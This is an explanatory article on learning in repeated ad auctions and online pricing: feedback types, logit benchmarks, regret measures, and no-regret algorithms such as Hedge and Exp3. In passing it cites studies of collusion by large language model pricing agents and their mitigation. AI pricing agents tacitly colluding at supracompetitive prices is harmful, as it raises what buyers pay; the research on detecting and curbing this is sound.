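# How bidders and sellers learn to compete without full information in advertising auctions and online markets

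## What bidders and sellers know, and how their learning is judged

Firms in online advertising and online retail compete in a very large number of small rounds. When someone opens a web page, the site's owner can auction the advertising space before the page loads, and one advertiser may bid in millions of these auctions. On a retail site, sellers of similar goods post prices and change them through the day, often with software that tracks competitors' prices. Economists call a single round the stage game and the whole sequence a repeated game.

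Advertisers and online sellers mostly do not know the market they are in, although textbook models of competition often assume that firms do. They try bids and prices and track the results, often using a learning algorithm, a rule that chooses the next bid or price based on earlier results. Their rivals are doing the same, so a price that earned a lot last week may earn little today for no reason the seller can observe.

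### Advertising auctions

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose an advertising slot is worth $6 to an advertiser. Its bid decides whether it wins but not what it pays, so $6 is its best bid whatever its rivals do. A higher bid would add only wins that cost more than $6, and a lower one would give up wins that cost less. The advertiser therefore needs to know only its own value.

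Search advertising follows a version of this rule. Google charges an advertiser only what it needed to beat the competitor immediately below it, or a reserve price if there is none. Google ranks ads by a score called Ad Rank, which combines the bid with the quality of the ad and the context of the search. According to Google, a relevant ad can therefore win a higher position at a lower price than a rival with a larger bid.

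In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid. An advertiser that bids $6 for a slot worth $6 makes no profit, so it has to bid less to make one, which the industry calls bid shading. How much less depends on the rivals. If the highest rival bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $10, a bid of b wins with probability b/10 and earns 6 − b when it wins. The expected profit, (6 − b) × b/10, is largest at b = $3. If the highest rival bid always falls between $4 and $5, a bid of $3 never wins and the best bid is $5. The advertiser cannot tell which case it is in until it has seen some results.

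This became a practical problem when the market for display ads changed its rules. OpenX, AppNexus and other exchanges moved from second-price to first-price auctions around 2017, and Google's AdSense followed at the end of 2021, as Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Transparency in Repeated First-Price Auctions with Unknown Valuations*, recount. They also point to a second gap in the advertiser's knowledge. The worth of a slot depends on whether the person who sees the ad clicks or buys, and the advertiser can measure that only if it wins the auction and shows the ad. So they write a bidder's profit in one round as

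profit = (V − B) if B ≥ M, and 0 otherwise,

where B is the bid, M is the highest competing bid and V is the value of the slot. The bidder knows neither M nor V when it bids. What it learns afterwards depends on the platform, and Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues sort the possibilities into four grades.

| Feedback after the auction | Highest rival bid (M) | Value of the slot (V) |
|---|---|---|
| Full | always | always |
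| Transparent | always | only after a win |
| Semi-transparent | only after a loss | only after a win |
| Bandit | never | only after a win |

Google's exchange is close to the transparent case. Under Google's *Bid data sharing* policy, every bidder that submits a valid bid in a first-price auction receives the minimum bid that would have won, whether it won or lost, and nobody can opt out. According to the trade publication AdExchanger, in *facing the cruel reality of first price auctions*, most exchanges send some signal of this kind, and it has helped bidding software shade bids faster.

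Semi-transparent feedback arises when a platform announces only the winning bid. A loser then sees the bid it had to beat, while a winner sees only its own bid and cannot tell how much it overpaid. Statisticians call such data censored, and *Optimal No-Regret Learning in Repeated First-Price Auctions* studies how a bidder can learn from them. *Online Bidding for Contextual First-Price Auctions with Budgets under One-Sided Information Feedback* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds a fixed budget to the same problem. The feedback can also be false. *Do Not Trust The Auctioneer* (2026) considers an auctioneer that does not change the winner or the payment but mixes fake "shill" bids into what it reports to losers, who then overestimate the price of winning.

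### Two sellers in a logit market

Sellers who post prices face a different calculation, because a slightly higher price loses some customers and not all of them. Research on pricing algorithms has largely settled on one small market for testing this, and Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, describe it as the field's standard benchmark. Two sellers offer similar products, each at a cost of 1 per unit. Every customer buys from one of them or from neither, and a formula from statistics, the logit, gives the share of customers who choose seller 1:

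s₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) ÷ [ e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + e^(0/0.25) ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, and 2 is the quality of each product. The 0 in the last term is the quality of the outside option, buying nothing. The 0.25 measures differentiation, or how distinct customers find the products. The smaller it is, the more readily customers switch to the cheaper seller. With 100 potential customers, seller 1 earns 100 × (p₁ − 1) × s₁.

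Two prices serve as yardsticks, and Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, derives both. Start with a seller that takes its rival's price as given and considers a small increase. It gains the increase on every customer it keeps, a gain in proportion to s₁. It also loses customers at the rate s₁(1 − s₁)/0.25, and each of them was worth p₁ − 1. At the best price the gain and the loss balance, which after cancelling s₁ leaves

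p₁ = 1 + 0.25/(1 − s₁).

The markup over cost is the differentiation divided by the share of customers the seller does not serve. When both sellers satisfy this condition, neither can earn more by changing its price alone. This is a Nash equilibrium, and its price is the competitive price of this market. By symmetry, both sellers charge the same price, and the only solution is about 1.47. Each seller then serves 47.1% of customers, so the markup is 0.25/0.529, or about 0.473.

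Now suppose one owner controls both products and raises the two prices together. Customers no longer escape to the other seller, so the owner loses only those who stop buying, and the condition becomes

p = 1 + 0.25/(1 − 2s).

The monopoly price, which maximises the sellers' joint profit, is about 1.93. At that price, 36.5% of customers buy each product.

Each seller earns about 22.3 a period at the competitive price and 33.7 at the monopoly price. The monopoly price is hard to sustain because each seller can earn more by undercutting the other. If one stays at the monopoly price of 1.93 and the other cuts to about 1.66, the one that cuts earns 41.2 and its rival earns 20, less than at the competitive price. The debate about pricing algorithms is mainly about whether learning software will undercut in this way.

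The outside option limits the monopoly price even though its value is zero. Nisan and Zerah show that without it, the competitive price is hardly different, at 1.50 in these units, but the monopoly price has no upper limit, because customers who must buy from someone will pay any price.

Any price above the competitive one is supracompetitive, however it came about. To say how far above, researchers use the profit gain index:

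profit gain index = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The profit index is 0 at the competitive level and 1 at the monopoly level, so two sellers who each earn 28 a period score about 0.5. Lee (2026) points out in *Who Leads and Who Collects* that the index falls when sellers raise prices above the monopoly level. If both charge 2.35, they lose so many customers that profit falls back to its competitive level of 22.3 and the index is 0, although buyers are paying far more than the monopoly price. At still higher prices the index is negative. Lee therefore also reports an index built in the same way from prices, which is the measure Garra uses. A price of 2.35 scores about 1.9 on that index.

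The competitive and monopoly prices used as benchmarks depend on the market. With four sellers instead of two, Lee finds a competitive price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05. Garra adds a third seller that sets its price at random near 1.47, which lowers the competitive price for the two original sellers to 1.39 and their monopoly price to 1.56. A price of 1.60 is therefore modestly above the competitive price in the original market but above the monopoly price in Garra's.

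### What competitors cannot see

Crippa, Gur and Light (2023), in *Equilibria in Repeated Games under No-Regret with Dynamic Benchmarks*, study the case with the least information, in which a player sees only its own payoff after each round. It does not know how many rivals it has, who they are, what they did or what another action would have earned. This is called bandit feedback, after slot machines, because a gambler learns only what the machine just played has paid. Under full-information feedback, the player also sees what every other action would have earned in that round.

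Most real competitors have a level of information somewhere in between. In the experiments in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), which use the logit market above, each software seller knows its own cost and sees all prices from the last 100 periods along with its own sales and profit. The experimenters do not give it the demand formula or tell it whether its rival is a person or a program. Sellers on Amazon have similar information. Amazon's *Product Pricing API and Notifications FAQ* lists the featured offer price and the average selling price among the data that repricing software can collect.

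Seeing rivals' prices still leaves a seller far from full information. A bidder that knows the value of a slot and the highest rival bid can work out by subtraction what any other bid would have earned. But a seller that charged 1.60 while its rival charged 1.50 knows only how many units it sold at 1.60. Without the demand formula, it can learn how many it would have sold at 1.45 only by charging 1.45 on another day, when demand may have shifted.

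Bidders and sellers cannot see their rivals' costs, budgets or algorithms, and some of these change over time. When an advertiser spends its daily budget by mid-afternoon and drops out of the auctions, the remaining bidders notice only that winning has become cheaper. Many bidders avoid running out of money by pacing, which means scaling down all their bids by a common factor. To other bidders, pacing looks the same as a loss of interest.

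### Regret

Profit is a poor measure of how well a player has learned, because it also depends on the market. Researchers usually measure regret instead, which is how much more the player would have earned by following a benchmark chosen with hindsight. The simplest benchmark is a single action played in every round.

static regret = (total payoff of the best single action) − (total payoff earned)

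Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, divides static regret, also called external regret, by the number of rounds to get an average. An algorithm is "no-regret" if this average shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on, for every possible sequence of payoffs, including one that an opponent picks to make learning hard. The name is a slight overstatement, since such an algorithm may do badly for a long time first.

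How fast average regret can shrink depends on the feedback. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show this for first-price auctions in which values and rival bids come from one fixed but unknown distribution. With full or transparent feedback, the total regret that the best algorithm can guarantee over T auctions grows roughly as the square root of T. With semi-transparent feedback, it grows as T to the power 2/3. Over a million auctions, these rates give regret on the order of 1,000 and 10,000 respectively, so it matters a good deal to advertisers whether a winner sees the best losing bid. With bandit feedback, no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret vanishes, unless the distribution is smooth enough that good bids are not confined to a tiny range.

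Regret calculations hold rivals' past actions fixed, which is a bigger problem for sellers than for bidders. When the two logit sellers both charge the monopoly price of 1.93 for a thousand periods, either could have earned about 7 more per period by charging a constant 1.66, so each has a large static regret. But this assumes the rival would keep charging 1.93 for all thousand periods after losing two-fifths of its sales. That assumption is harmless for an advertiser among thousands of others but doubtful for one of two sellers. A seller with high regret may have kept its price high because it correctly expected its rival to respond to a cut.

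### A two-price market

A small example from Crippa and colleagues shows a different weakness of static regret. Two sellers with no production costs each choose a price of 2 or 4. A seller's demand is 4 minus its own price plus 0.75 times its rival's price. If both charge 4, each sells 4 − 4 + 3 = 3 units and earns 12. Profits for the other price pairs are calculated the same way.

| Seller's profit per period | Rival charges 2 | Rival charges 4 |
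|---|---|---|
| Seller charges 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Seller charges 4 | 6 | 12 |

A seller's best reply is to match its rival's price. If the rival charges 4 for the first third of the time and 2 for the rest, a seller that always charges 4 earns 12 for one third of the time and 6 for two thirds, an average of 8. A seller that always charges 2 earns 10 and then 7, which also averages 8. A seller that charges 4 and then 2 along with the rival earns 12 and then 7, an average of 8.67.

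So a seller that kept to one price throughout has zero static regret but still gives up two thirds of a unit per period, about 8% of its profit. The loss per period does not shrink over time, so it totals 2,000 over 3,000 periods. The example requires only that a rival change its price once, which is about the mildest kind of change that can happen in a market.

Dynamic regret fixes this by letting the benchmark change its action a limited number of times. With one change allowed, the seller that never moved has a dynamic regret of 0.67 per period. Without the limit, the benchmark would play the best reply to each of the rival's moves as if it knew them in advance, and no algorithm can guarantee vanishing average regret against that benchmark when the opponent is arbitrary. Crippa and colleagues show that average dynamic regret can still vanish if the number of permitted changes grows more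 slowly than the number of rounds.

Swap regret measures how much a player could have gained by replacing each action, in all the rounds where they used it, with the single action that would have done best in those rounds. A seller reviewing a year of prices this way might find that 4 was the right choice for the days they charged it, but that 3 would have earned more in total over the days they charged 2. Internal regret is nearly the same, but it replaces one action at a time rather than all at once. Hartline notes that low swap regret always implies low static regret, but the reverse does not hold in general.

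In the two-price market, the swap regret and static regret tests are equivalent, because replacing every price of 2 with 4 gives the same result as charging 4 throughout. The seller that always charged 4 passes both.

### Equilibrium

Regret measures one player's performance. When several players learn at once, theorists look at how often each combination of actions occurred and check whether those frequencies meet the conditions for an equilibrium of the stage game.

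In a Nash equilibrium, players act independently and none can gain by changing only its own behaviour. The two-price market has one equilibrium at (2, 2), where each seller earns 7, and another at (4, 4), where each earns 12. In a third, both sellers randomise and charge 4 a third of the time. The rival in the earlier example did the same, which is why both fixed prices earned 8 on average. Because this market has several equilibria, its "competitive price" is ambiguous. The logit market has only one, so it is a better place to test whether prices are too high.

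In a correlated equilibrium, players need not randomise independently. Hartline explains it with a mediator who draws a combination of actions from a known distribution and privately tells each player only its own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if every player does best to follow each instruction it might receive. If the mediator tossed a coin and told both sellers to charge 2 on heads and 4 on tails, both would obey, and each would earn 9.5 on average. Sellers who randomised independently could not produce this pattern, because their prices would sometimes differ. Learning algorithms need no mediator, because a shared history can coordinate them just as well.

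Coarse correlated equilibrium is a weaker condition still. It requires only that each player do at least as well on average by following the instructions as by ignoring them and always playing one action. Theorists also call the set of these patterns the Hannan set. Hartline shows how it differs from correlated equilibrium with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie −6 to both players. Suppose play alternates between scissors against paper and paper against scissors. Both players average 0, and no fixed action does better. Always playing rock also averages 0, because it wins half the rounds and loses the other half, while always playing paper or scissors averages less because it ties in half the rounds. The pattern is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to play paper can infer that the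 opponent has scissors and would rather play rock.

All players have zero static regret if and only if their joint pattern of play is a coarse correlated equilibrium, and zero swap regret if and only if it is a correlated equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated one, so a stricter test of regret leaves fewer possible outcomes. The remaining outcomes can still differ widely. In the two-price market, sellers have zero regret of every kind whether they all charge 2 forever or all charge 4 forever, but their customers pay twice as much in the second case.

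Evidence on how real learners fare within that range comes from mathematical proofs about algorithms, computer simulations of trial-and-error learners, experiments with language models and with people, logs of advertising auctions, and price records from retail markets.

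## Proofs about one learner in a changing market

The strongest guarantees for learning in markets apply to one player at a time. They bound the regret of a single bidder or seller even when its rivals can do almost anything. The player doesn't need to know its rivals' costs, budgets or algorithms.

### Why a learning rule needs randomness

The simplest way to learn from past results is to play whatever would have earned the most so far. Theorists call this rule follow-the-leader. Hartline notes that it is optimal when payoffs come from the same distribution in every round, but that it can fail completely when they do not. Suppose a seller chooses between two prices, A and B, and starts with A:

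| Round | A would earn | B would earn | Leader before the round | Seller earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | none (plays A) | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | B | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | A | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | B | 0 |

If the pattern continues for 1,000 rounds, the seller earns nothing, while either price kept throughout would have earned about 500.

Any deterministic learning rule can be made to have high regret, because an opponent who knows the rule can predict the player's next action. In Hartline's proof, the opponent gives that action a payoff of 0 and every other action a payoff of 1, so the player earns nothing. At least one action was chosen in no more than half of the rounds, and playing it in every round would have earned at least half the maximum. The player's average regret is therefore at least one half, however long the game lasts.

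### Exponential weights

The standard remedy is to choose at random, with odds that favour the actions that have done well. The best-known algorithm of this kind is exponential weights, also called Hedge, which dates from the 1990s. It works as follows:

1. Give every action a weight of 1.
2. In each round, choose an action at random, with a probability equal to its share of the total weight.
3. Look at what each action would have earned, and multiply its weight by (1 + ε)^(payoff/h).

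Here h is the largest possible payoff and ε is the learning rate. With ε = 1 and payoffs of 0 or 1, a success doubles an action's weight. Hartline's four-round example then runs like this:

| Round | Payoffs of A and B | Weights of A and B | Chance of playing A | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 2, 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 0, 1 | 4, 1 | 4/5 | 1/5 |
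| 4 | 0, 1 | 4, 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The player expects to earn 1.7 in total, against 2 for either action played throughout. For k actions, Hartline proves that

expected total payoff ≥ (1 − ε) × (total of the best single action) − (h/ε) × ln k.

A high learning rate makes the player overreact to noise, which costs it up to a share ε of the best total. A low rate makes it slow to find the good actions, which costs up to (h/ε) ln k. The two losses balance at ε = √(ln k / T), where T is the number of rounds, and the bound becomes

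average regret ≤ 2h × √(ln k / T).

With 10 prices and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 3% of the largest possible payoff. With 100 prices it rises to 4.3%, because it depends on the number of prices only through its logarithm.

However, 3% of the largest payoff can be a large part of the typical one. The advertiser whose slot is worth $6 and whose highest rival bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $10 can earn at most $0.90 per auction on average. Its largest possible payoff is $6, from winning with a bid of almost nothing, and 3% of that is $0.18, a fifth of its best average profit.

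Hartline also describes an algorithm whose proof is easier to follow. It keeps follow-the-leader but gives each action a random head start. For each action, the player tosses a coin that lands heads with probability ε until the first head, and credits the action with h for each tail. With probability at least 1 − ε, the leader is ahead by more than h. No single round can overturn such a lead, so an opponent can no longer make the player switch back and forth as in the first table. The head starts sometimes favour a poor action, and the bound is slightly worse, at 3.6% in the case above.

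### Learning from one payoff at a time

A seller without a demand formula cannot carry out step 3, because it sees only what its own price earned. The Exp3 algorithm instead estimates the payoff of every action. It records 0 for each action the player did not take, and it divides the payoff of the chosen action by the probability that the player would choose it. If a price had a 20% chance of being chosen and earned 3, Exp3 records 15. Over many rounds it would record 15 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise, which averages to the true payoff of 3.

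The estimates are right on average but vary widely. If the algorithm had picked the price with a probability of only 0.1%, it would have recorded 3,000 from a single sale. Exp3 therefore ignores the weights in a small share of rounds and picks an action uniformly at random. This keeps every action's probability above a minimum, which limits how large the estimates can get.

The cost of learning this way is substantial. Hartline cites an analysis by Auer and colleagues from 2002, which bounds the average regret of Exp3 by

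2.63h × √(k ln k / T).

The bound now depends on the number of actions itself, not only on its logarithm. For 10 prices and 10,000 rounds, it is about 13% of the largest payoff, compared with 3% under full information, and it takes about 173,000 rounds to fall to 3%. With 100 prices, the bound after 10,000 rounds is 56%, which guarantees little. A seller who learns only from its own sales therefore has a good reason to test few prices, while an advertiser that knows its values and receives the minimum winning bid can consider many bids.

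### Tracking a rival that changes

These algorithms guarantee only low static regret, which is a weak guarantee when a rival changes its price. In the two-price market of Crippa and colleagues, the rival drops from 4 to 2 after a third of the time. Suppose the market runs for 300,000 periods and a seller using exponential weights sees what both prices would have earned in each. By the time the rival switches, a price of 4 would have earned 200,000 more in total than a price of 2, and its weight is nearly a hundred billion times as large. After the switch, that lead shrinks by only 1 per period, so the seller keeps charging 4 more than 90% of the time until about the last 17,000 periods. Its static regret is low, but it misses nearly all the extra profit that one well-timed price change would have earned.

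Crippa and colleagues describe two ways to fix this. The first, which dates back to Herbster and Warmuth (1998), moves a little of the total weight to every action after each round, so that no action falls too far behind. If each price in the example kept at least a thousandth of the total weight, a price of 2 would catch up about 55,000 periods after the rival's switch instead of 200,000. A higher learning rate would shorten the delay further. The second is to restart the algorithm on a schedule, discarding what it has learned. Both make the player spend more time on actions that have recently done badly.

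With such repairs, average dynamic regret vanishes as long as the number of switches in the benchmark grows more slowly than the number of rounds, for example from 1,000 switches in a million rounds to 10,000 in a hundred million. Crippa and colleagues prove that this holds however the rivals behave, even if they react to the player's past actions.

The guarantee fails if the benchmark may switch in a fixed share of the rounds. Suppose the rival in the two-price market tosses a coin each period to choose between 2 and 4. The seller cannot foresee the toss, so it can earn at most 9 on average, by always charging 4. A benchmark that may switch in a tenth of the periods can usually charge 4 but drop to 2 for a single period when that earns 1 more. Each drop takes two switches, so it can do this in one period out of twenty, which keeps it ahead of the seller by an average of 0.05 per period however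 long they play. The only exception is a game in which one action is best whatever the rivals do, as for a bidder in a second-price auction who knows its own value.

### Variation budgets

Another approach limits how much the market can change and compares the learner with a benchmark that plays the best action in every round. *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2013) takes the largest change in any action's expected payoff from each round to the next and requires these changes to add up to no more than a variation budget, V. If payoffs run from 0 to 1 and the expected profit from one price rises from 0.2 to 0.8, while the profits from other prices change less in each round, the total is 0.6 whether the rise takes a day or a year. An algorithm can make average regret approach zero if V grows more slowly than the number of rounds, but no algorithm can if V grows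 in proportion to the number of rounds.

The same three researchers worked out the bandit case in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (2014). Their algorithm, Rexp3, runs Exp3 in batches and starts afresh with each one. A long batch gives the player more data, but the early data may be out of date by the end. To see how the two effects trade off, leave aside the number of actions and take a batch of D rounds. Exp3 loses about √D per batch compared with the best single action in that batch. Over T/D batches this adds up to T/√D. Changes within the batches cost about V × D more. The two losses are equal when D is about (T/V)^(2/3), and total regret is then of the order of

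V^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

For 10 actions, 10,000 rounds and a budget of 3, the full formula calls for a restart about every 635 rounds.

No algorithm can improve on this rate by more than a factor logarithmic in the number of actions. The proof constructs a market in which one action is slightly better than the others, and the better action is redrawn at random at the start of each batch. Its advantage is just small enough that no player can detect it before the batch ends.

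In simulations with two actions and up to 40,000 rounds, the regret of Rexp3 grew roughly as T to the power 0.70 when the budget was fixed, close to the predicted 0.67. When the budget grew as the square root of T, the estimated power was 0.92, above the predicted 0.83. The formula therefore somewhat underestimated how fast regret grew over horizons of this length.

Learning is harder with a fixed variation budget than with a fixed number of changes. Earlier algorithms achieve regret of order √T if the best action changes only a few times, but a fixed budget allows many tiny changes, which raises the rate to T^(2/3). A rival that alternates between 2 and 4 every day exceeds any budget that grows more slowly than the number of days, so Rexp3's guarantee no longer applies. The guarantee of Crippa and colleagues still holds, but it is weak here because its benchmark switches too rarely to follow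 the rival.

### First-price auctions

Bidders have an advantage over the general learner in these proofs because one auction can reveal how several bids would have done. *Optimal No-Regret Learning in Repeated First-Price Auctions*, by Han, Zhou and Weissman, uses this advantage when the platform announces only the winning bid. The paper assumes that the bidder knows what each slot is worth to it before bidding, and that the highest rival bid comes from a fixed but unknown distribution.

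Winners do not learn how low they could have bid, so a bidder could start by bidding 0 in a block of auctions, losing them, and recording the winning bids. Over a million auctions, the best length for this block is about 10,000, which is enough to estimate the rival bids to within about 1%. The remaining error adds about another 10,000 to the regret over the rest of the auctions. Total regret grows as T^(2/3), where T is the number of auctions.

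Han, Zhou and Weissman improve on this by using two facts. The best bid never falls when the value of the slot rises, and a bidder can learn from one bid what every higher bid would have earned. If the bid loses, the bidder sees the winning bid, and if it wins, every higher bid would have won too. Low bids are therefore the most informative. Their algorithm drops the bids that did worse according to past results and plays the lowest of those that remain, so it explores and earns at the same time. Its regret grows as √T × (log T)², and no algorithm can do better than √T.

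That version also requires the bidder's own values to follow a fixed distribution. For values that arrive in any order, the three authors use a different method, which splits the range of bids into intervals and estimates the chance that the highest rival bid lies in each. Its regret grows as √T × (log T)³. If the bidder learned only whether it had won, the best possible rate would be T^(2/3).

These bounds describe growth over very long horizons. Over a million auctions, (log T)² is about 190, so if the constants in the formulas are near 1, the improved bound is about 190,000 and the simple plan's is about 10,000. The proof shows that the improved algorithm eventually does better, but it is not a forecast of an advertiser's losses this month.

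The rate also depends on the bidder knowing its values. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed that the rate worsens to T^(2/3) if the bidder learns them only by winning.

Rivals who adjust their own bids will not produce bids from a fixed distribution. *Learning to Bid Optimally and Efficiently in Adversarial First-price Auctions* (Han, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) allows both values and rival bids to be arbitrary, though the bidder must now see the highest rival bid after every auction. Since the value changes from slot to slot, the benchmark is a bidding rule that turns each value into a bid. Regret of order √T is achievable against the best rule whose bid never changes by more than the value does. If the benchmark can be any rule whose bid rises with the value, including rules with sudden jumps, no algorithm can guarantee that average regret vanishes.

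The practical version of their algorithm arranges bidding rules in a tree, from coarse to fine, and applies exponential weights at each level. It beat three existing bidding methods on each of three first-price auction datasets from Verizon Media, where two of the authors worked. Each of the other methods did well on some of the data and badly on the rest. But a test on recorded auctions keeps the rivals' bids fixed, so it cannot show how rivals would have responded to the new bids.

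### Second-price auctions with unknown values

Weed, Perchet and Rigollet (2015), in *Online learning in repeated auctions*, study second-price auctions in which a bidder observes an item's value, possibly with noise, only after winning it. The main danger is underestimating the value, because the bidder will then stop winning and get no more observations that could correct the mistake.

Their rule, UCBID, therefore bids deliberately high. It starts with the maximum bid of 1, and in round t it bids

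(average value over the auctions won so far) + √(3 ln t / 2w),

where w is the number of auctions won, and it never bids above 1. After 100 wins in 1,000 auctions with an average value of 0.40, the rule bids 0.72. After 10,000 wins in 100,000 auctions with the same average, it bids 0.44. Overbidding is cheap in this format, because it costs money only when the highest rival bid falls between the true value and the bidder's own bid.

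The bound depends on how often that can happen. If the highest rival bid never falls between the true value and 0.1 above it, UCBID's total regret over a million auctions is at most about 1,660, or 0.17% of the maximum payoff. If rivals may bid anywhere, it is at most about 18,200, or 1.8%. These figures are actual limits because the bound, unlike many results in this field, has explicit constants. The rivals' bids may follow any pattern, even one meant to hurt the bidder, as long as they are independent of the noise in the bidder's values. UCBID also works without reports of past rival bids.

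If both the values and the rival bids may be arbitrary, the bidder has to randomise again. Weed and colleagues give a second algorithm, ExpTree, which splits the range of bids at every rival bid it sees and runs exponential weights over the resulting intervals. It occasionally bids 1 to learn the value, or 0 to learn the price. Its regret is at most 4√(T × ln(1/w)), where w here is the width of the interval that contains the best bid. The dependence on w is unavoidable because rivals can make the problem arbitrarily hard by placing their bids ever closer around the best one, although a minimum step between bids would limit this.

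### The newest bidding results

Recent work compares a learner with the best bid in each auction instead of the best fixed rule. Hu, Fan and colleagues (2025) use this benchmark in *Learning to Bid in Non-Stationary Repeated First-Price Auctions* to study how much rival bids can change before bidders can no longer approach it.

Hu and colleagues measure change by the rivals' bids rather than by the bidder's payoffs. The two measures can differ greatly because in a first-price auction a small change in a bid can cause a large change in payoff. If the item is worth 1 to the bidder and the highest rival bid is 0.50, a bid of 0.51 earns 0.49 and a bid of 0.49 earns nothing. Suppose the highest rival bid alternates between zero and one cent. The payoff from bidding 0 then jumps between the item's full value and nothing, which counts as a full change in every round under the variation budget of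 Besbes and colleagues. But the bidder can bid one cent every time and lose almost nothing. Hu and colleagues' measure counts a change of only one cent per round.

Two measures of how much the market changes are V, the total distance that the highest rival bid moves, and L, the number of times it changes. When the bidder sees the highest rival bid after each auction, the best achievable regret grows as √(T × V) or as L, up to logarithmic factors, and a combined algorithm achieves whichever is smaller. Regret can grow as L because a bidder that repeats the last rival bid it saw, whenever the slot is worth that much, makes a mistake only when the rival bid has changed. If either measure grows in proportion to T, no algorithm can make average regret shrink to zero.

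For bidders who learn only whether they won, Hu and colleagues credit Balseiro and colleagues with cutting regret from T^(3/4) to T^(2/3) when rival bids are arbitrary and the bidder knows the distribution of its own values. In 2024, Schneider and Zimmert removed the need to know that distribution. Knowing it still matters when an auction sells several units at once and winners pay what they bid. For these auctions, *Learning to Bid in Discriminatory Auctions with Budget Constraints* (2026) achieves regret of √T if the bidder knows the distribution and T^(2/3) if it does not. Whether an algorithm can close this gap remains open.

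Most papers from 2026 add a budget to these problems. Wang and Jiang's *Adaptive Bidding Policies for First-Price Auctions with Budget Constraints under Non-stationarity* (2026) adds one in changing markets, and *Learning to Bid with Unknown Private Values in Budget-Constrained First-Price Auctions* (2026) adds one for bidders who must learn what a slot is worth.

### Rivals as part of nature

All these proofs treat rivals as part of the environment. Hartline calls the basic model stateless, meaning that an action affects only that round's payoff. Several of the guarantees hold even when rivals react, including those of Crippa and colleagues and of a modified version of ExpTree. But regret is still calculated with the rivals' actual bids or prices held fixed.

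With only one competitor, this can leave out the most important effect of a seller's price, which is how the rival responds. If the rival in the logit market holds its price at the monopoly level, a seller using exponential weights will learn to undercut it, which earns 7.5 more per period than matching it. If the rival then drops to the competitive price for good, the seller will earn at least 11.4 less per period than it did by matching. The algorithm leaves out that loss because, for each price the rival sets, it compares only the payoffs available at that price.

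## Proofs about everyone learning at once

The guarantees for a single learner hold whatever its rivals do, including when they are learning too. If every player has low regret, some combinations of bids or prices cannot persist, which limits how the market as a whole can behave. How tight those limits are depends on the kind of regret, the auction format and the algorithms.

### Why average play reaches an equilibrium

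If two sellers have posted prices for 1,000 days and neither has any static regret, a random draw from their daily price pairs is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Suppose a mediator picks one of those days at random and tells each seller the price it charged that day. A seller that follows the mediator expects to earn its average profit over the 1,000 days. A seller that ignores the mediator and always charges 4 expects to earn what a constant price of 4 would have averaged against its rival's actual prices. With zero static regret, neither 4 nor any other constant price would have beaten the seller's average profit. Neither seller can therefore expect to gain by ignoring the mediator and charging a constant price, which is the definition of a coarse correlated equilibrium. Hartline proves the result this way.

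When regret is small but not zero, the same argument gives an approximate equilibrium. For example, if both sellers use exponential weights with full information to choose among 10 prices over 10,000 rounds, neither could have gained more than about 3% of the largest payoff by switching to a constant price.

A seller has zero swap regret if, for each price it charged, no other price would have earned more in total on the days it charged that price. If this is true of every seller, their record of daily prices forms a correlated equilibrium. When a day is drawn at random from the record and each seller is told only its own price for that day, a seller told to charge 2 has no reason to charge anything else, because no other price would have earned more over the days it charged 2.

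Ordinary exponential weights does not guarantee low swap regret, but Hartline describes a method by Blum and Mansour (2007) that does. The player runs one copy of the algorithm for each action and combines their probabilities. Suppose there are two actions, and copy A gives action A a probability of 70% while copy B gives it 60%. The player picks A with probability 2/3, because using copy A two thirds of the time and copy B one third of the time also leads to A two thirds of the time. The player then gives copy A two thirds of each payoff and copy B one third. Because copy A has low static regret, the player could not have gained much by switching to another action whenever it played A. The method learns more slowly than ordinary exponential weights. With 10 prices and 10,000 rounds, the bound on average swap regret is 9.6% of the largest payoff.

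These equilibria describe the record of play and not what anyone does on a given day. Hartline shows the difference with the version of rock-paper-scissors in which a tie costs both players 6. Suppose the players take turns to switch to whatever beats the opponent's current action:

| Round | Player 1 | Player 2 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | scissors | 1 |
| 2 | rock | paper | 2 |
| 3 | scissors | paper | 1 |
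| 4 | scissors | rock | 2 |
| 5 | paper | rock | 1 |
| 6 | paper | scissors | 2 |

Round 7 is the same as round 1, and the cycle repeats forever. Neither player has swap regret. For example, when player 1 chose rock, the opponent chose scissors once and paper once, so rock averaged 0, while paper would have averaged −3.5 and scissors −2.5. The record of play is therefore a correlated equilibrium, although neither player settles on an action or on fixed odds.

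The game's only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose independently, with equal odds for each move. They would then tie a third of the time and lose an average of 2 per round, compared with no average loss in the cycle. Learners who fail to reach a Nash equilibrium can thus do better than those who reach one. Theorists do not expect learning to find Nash equilibria quickly in general, because no algorithm can compute one in a reasonable time for every two-player game under standard assumptions in computer science.

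### How much value learners can waste

An advertising auction is efficient if each slot goes to the advertiser that values it most. To measure how far a market may fall short, theorists use the price of anarchy, the ratio of the best possible total value to the total value in the worst equilibrium. Total value, or welfare, includes both the seller's revenue and the bidders' profits.

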